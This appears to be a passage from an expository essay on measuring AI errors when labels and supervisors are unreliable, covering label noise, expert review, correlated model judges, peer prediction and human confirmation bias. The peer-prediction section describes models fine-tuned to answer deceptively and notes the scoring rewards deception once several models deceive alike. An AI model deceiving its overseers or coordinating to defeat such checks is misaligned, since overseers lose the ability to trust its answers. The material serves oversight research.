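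Labels tend to be worse on hard items. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Selecting items that a model gets wrong concentrates the bad labels further. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used 50,000 ImageNet photographs that people had relabelled. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of them. It was wrong for 28% of the photographs that one standard classifier got wrong, about a quarter of the total, which implies between 5% and 6% for the rest. It was wrong for 61% of the photographs that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong.

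This happens partly because a wrong label makes a correct model look wrong. Wrong labels also make a correct supervisor look wrong when researchers sort items by signed confidence. If a supervisor gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 but the label is wrong, its signed confidence is recorded as 0.1 and the item counts as unknown. In the invented test of 100 items, suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong, spread evenly. About 5 of the 50 items that the supervisor knows would move into the unknown region, and 1 or 2 of the 15 it gets confidently wrong would move out. About 16% of the labels in the unknown region would then be wrong, compared with 3% in the known region. A student with a true error rate of 10% everywhere would have a measured error rate of about 23% in the unknown region and 13% in the known region. The uncertainty band avoids this sorting problem because researchers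 can find it without labels.

If researchers know how many labels are wrong, they can reverse the formula:

e = (measured error − n) / (1 − 2n)

For the unknown region, this gives (0.26 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.10, the true rate. But the estimate is very sensitive to n. If researchers assumed that 15% of the labels were wrong, they would estimate an error rate of 16%, and if they assumed that 25% were, they would estimate 2%.

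### Experts, outcomes and automatic checks

The most direct way to get better labels is to ask someone who knows more than the supervisor. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review questions in their own subfields. The grader had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol wrong on 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. The physicists found a faulty question or reference answer in 86 of these cases, a grading mistake in 4 and a real model error in 8.

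For four of their six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions the model seemed to get wrong. That would not be enough for comparing regions. In the example above, it would remove the false errors but miss items where the student and the label give the same wrong answer. Measured error would fall to 9.8% in the known region and 8% in the unknown region, so the student would now look slightly better there. Experts should instead review a random sample from each region without seeing the student's answers.

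Some items have no correct label for an expert to find. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists preference pairs with nearly equivalent answers among the recurring sources of label noise. A supervisor's confidence is likely to be close to 0.5 on such pairs, so they would fall in the uncertainty band. Researchers should count them separately, because neither choice is really an error. Experts also can't help when the supervisor is already the most knowledgeable person available.

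A supervisor who cannot judge a prediction can wait and label it by what happens. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three language models' forecasts on 568 questions with the actual outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Without the outcomes, a supervisor could have mistaken the models' agreement for accuracy. But a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, since an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. Some answers may also have been in the models' training data. The method is unsuitable for dangerous advice, because waiting for the outcome would mean letting the harm happen.

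For other tasks, a program can check the answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) collects 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This works even when no human supervisor knows the answer. However, GPT-6 Astra resolved only 3% of the conjectures with a budget of $300 each, and a failed attempt doesn't show whether a conjecture is true.

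Software tests are easier to write than formal proofs, but less reliable. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Some tests reject correct programs because they require details that aren't in the instructions, and others accept incomplete programs. Most harmlessness judgements have no such test.

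### Agreement among models

When no one can check an answer, researchers might ask several models and take the majority view. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately

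k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The "truth" was the majority opinion of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of these errors may reflect ambiguous questions.

Agreement seems least useful on hard items. In *FUSE* (2026), a simple combination of verifier models chose among 50 attempts at each of 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It picked a correct answer 51.4% of the time, slightly less than the 52.1% from choosing at random. Using better models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes.

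Shared mistakes are especially harmful when the panel resembles the student. Suppose the panel mislabels 20% of the unknown region, including all of the 10% that the student gets wrong. The measured error would be 10%, the same as the true rate, but the measurement would count only correct answers as errors and miss every real error.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction uses the relations between answers without simply following the majority. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, an ICLR paper, applied it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a smaller model, called the expert, estimates how probable each answer is. An answer earns a high score if reading it helps the expert predict the other models' answers:

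score = ln P(another model's answer, after reading this one) − ln P(another model's answer)

An answer's score is ln 2, or about 0.69, if reading it raises the probability of another model's answer from 0.2 to 0.4, and about -0.69 if reading it lowers that probability from 0.2 to 0.1. These scores are summed over the other models, and the calculation uses no true labels.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium when all the models share the same prior beliefs, so no model can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. When prior beliefs differ, honest answers are still approximately an equilibrium if the group of models is large and varied.

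They tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 domains, using the true answers only to measure accuracy. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Then they trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct judgements of a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

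The method also separated honest models from deceptive ones when the expert was more than 100 times smaller than the models it assessed. A model that judged answers directly did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert depends more on the answers it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and receives a lower score.

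Scoring by region, however, requires knowing which individual answers are right, and the results there are much weaker. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was at most 0.19, and with a 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. This can explain only part of the shortfall, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would have a correlation of about 0.8. Across whole domains, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.50. It reached 0.80 in mathematics but was −0.56 in general knowledge.

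Peer prediction is therefore better suited to ranking models than to labelling test items. It can also fail when many models deceive in the same way. In one test with four models, the expert rewarded deception once at least two were deceptive, although a smaller expert often still favoured honesty. The method is designed to reward models for reporting what they believe, so it does not protect against a mistaken belief that they all share.

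### People who have already seen the answer

A human supervisor's uncertainty is also hard to measure once they have read the student's answer. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, AAAI 2026) examined how people check answers from an AI system they know is usually right.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first gave a probability for each answer, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to research. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

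The suggestions did not help participants, who were right on 73% of the questions with them and 74% without them. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have given 75%. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, because people may have gained confidence whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. The experiment can't fully separate this from the effect of misleading search results, because only ten people worked without AI answers, and they were right 73% of the time.

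An earlier experiment with 192 people gave a more hopeful result. Those who read arguments for both answers before talking to the model were more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, although their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods and that one can conclude little from their results about the prospects of human oversight in general.

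Reading a student's wrong answer could make a person more confident and cause a blind-spot score to miss the error. Suppose a person gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, then reads the student's wrong answer and lowers it to 0.2. If the uncertainty band runs from 0.25 to 0.75, the item now falls outside it and counts as one the person seems to know. Researchers should therefore record confidence before showing the student's answer.

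People's labels can be misleading for the same reason. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with an AI model did better than either alone. They suggest that people often gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. If a supervisor labels test items this way, the labels in the unknown region are the student's answers, so the student's measured error there is zero.

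### What a few clean labels can settle

Li and Cai study the related problem of choosing which of several weak supervisors a student should learn from. They prove that, for students that learn by a linear rule, unlabelled data may not be enough to make this choice, even if researchers have an unlimited amount of it and train every candidate student.

In one example, each input has three features, u, z and v, each randomly 1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. Supervisor 1 predicts 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 predicts −2u + z − v. The correct value is either ½u + v or −½u − v.

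| | Correct value is ½u + v | Correct value is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error after learning from supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Average squared error after learning from supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The inputs, the supervisors' predictions and the trained students are identical in both columns, so only true labels can show which supervisor is better. Here one exact label would be enough, because the two possible values always have opposite signs.

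More generally, Li and Cai show that n randomly chosen clean labels can find a mixture of supervisors whose expected error exceeds that of the best mixture by at most

v² × d / n

where v² is an upper limit on the average squared label at any input, and d is at most the number of supervisors minus one. In the example, v² is 2.25 and d is 1, so 100 labels keep the expected excess to 0.0225 or less. An equal mixture of the two supervisors would have an excess of 0.25. The size of the student doesn't enter the formula. The labels may be noisy, but their errors must average out at each input, which would not happen if an expert repeatedly made the same mistake.

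Like Li and Cai's result on inherited errors, this one concerns average error and doesn't show where a student's errors fall. But unlabelled data have the same limitation when researchers score by region. Reversing every true label in the unknown region would leave all the models' answers unchanged but raise a student's error rate there from 10% to 90%.

The result does not mean that a handful of labels is enough for every region. Estimating an error rate of about 10% to within 3 percentage points takes about 400 clean labels in each region. Li and Cai warn that random sampling can also miss rare inputs. If a type of input makes up 1% of the data, 100 random labels have a 37% chance of including none of it. Labels are also needed to find the items that a supervisor gets confidently wrong, though not to sample within the uncertainty band.

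Researchers can measure the effect of a conflicting goal with fewer labels. With two possible answers, an item is a loss or a repair only if the reference student and the conflicted student disagree, and researchers can find these items without labels. In the invented test of 4,000 items, the students disagreed on 500, so labelling those would show which were the 300 losses and which the 200 repairs, and give the supervisor's signed confidence on each. Training the ceiling model would still require true labels.

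These 500 labels have to be accurate, because a wrong one turns a loss into a repair or a repair into a loss. Where only the strong model knew the answer, there were 105 losses and 75 repairs. If 20% of the labels for these items were wrong, and the items stayed in the same region, researchers would expect to count 99 losses and 81 repairs. The net loss would shrink from 30 to 18, so label errors would hide part of the damage.
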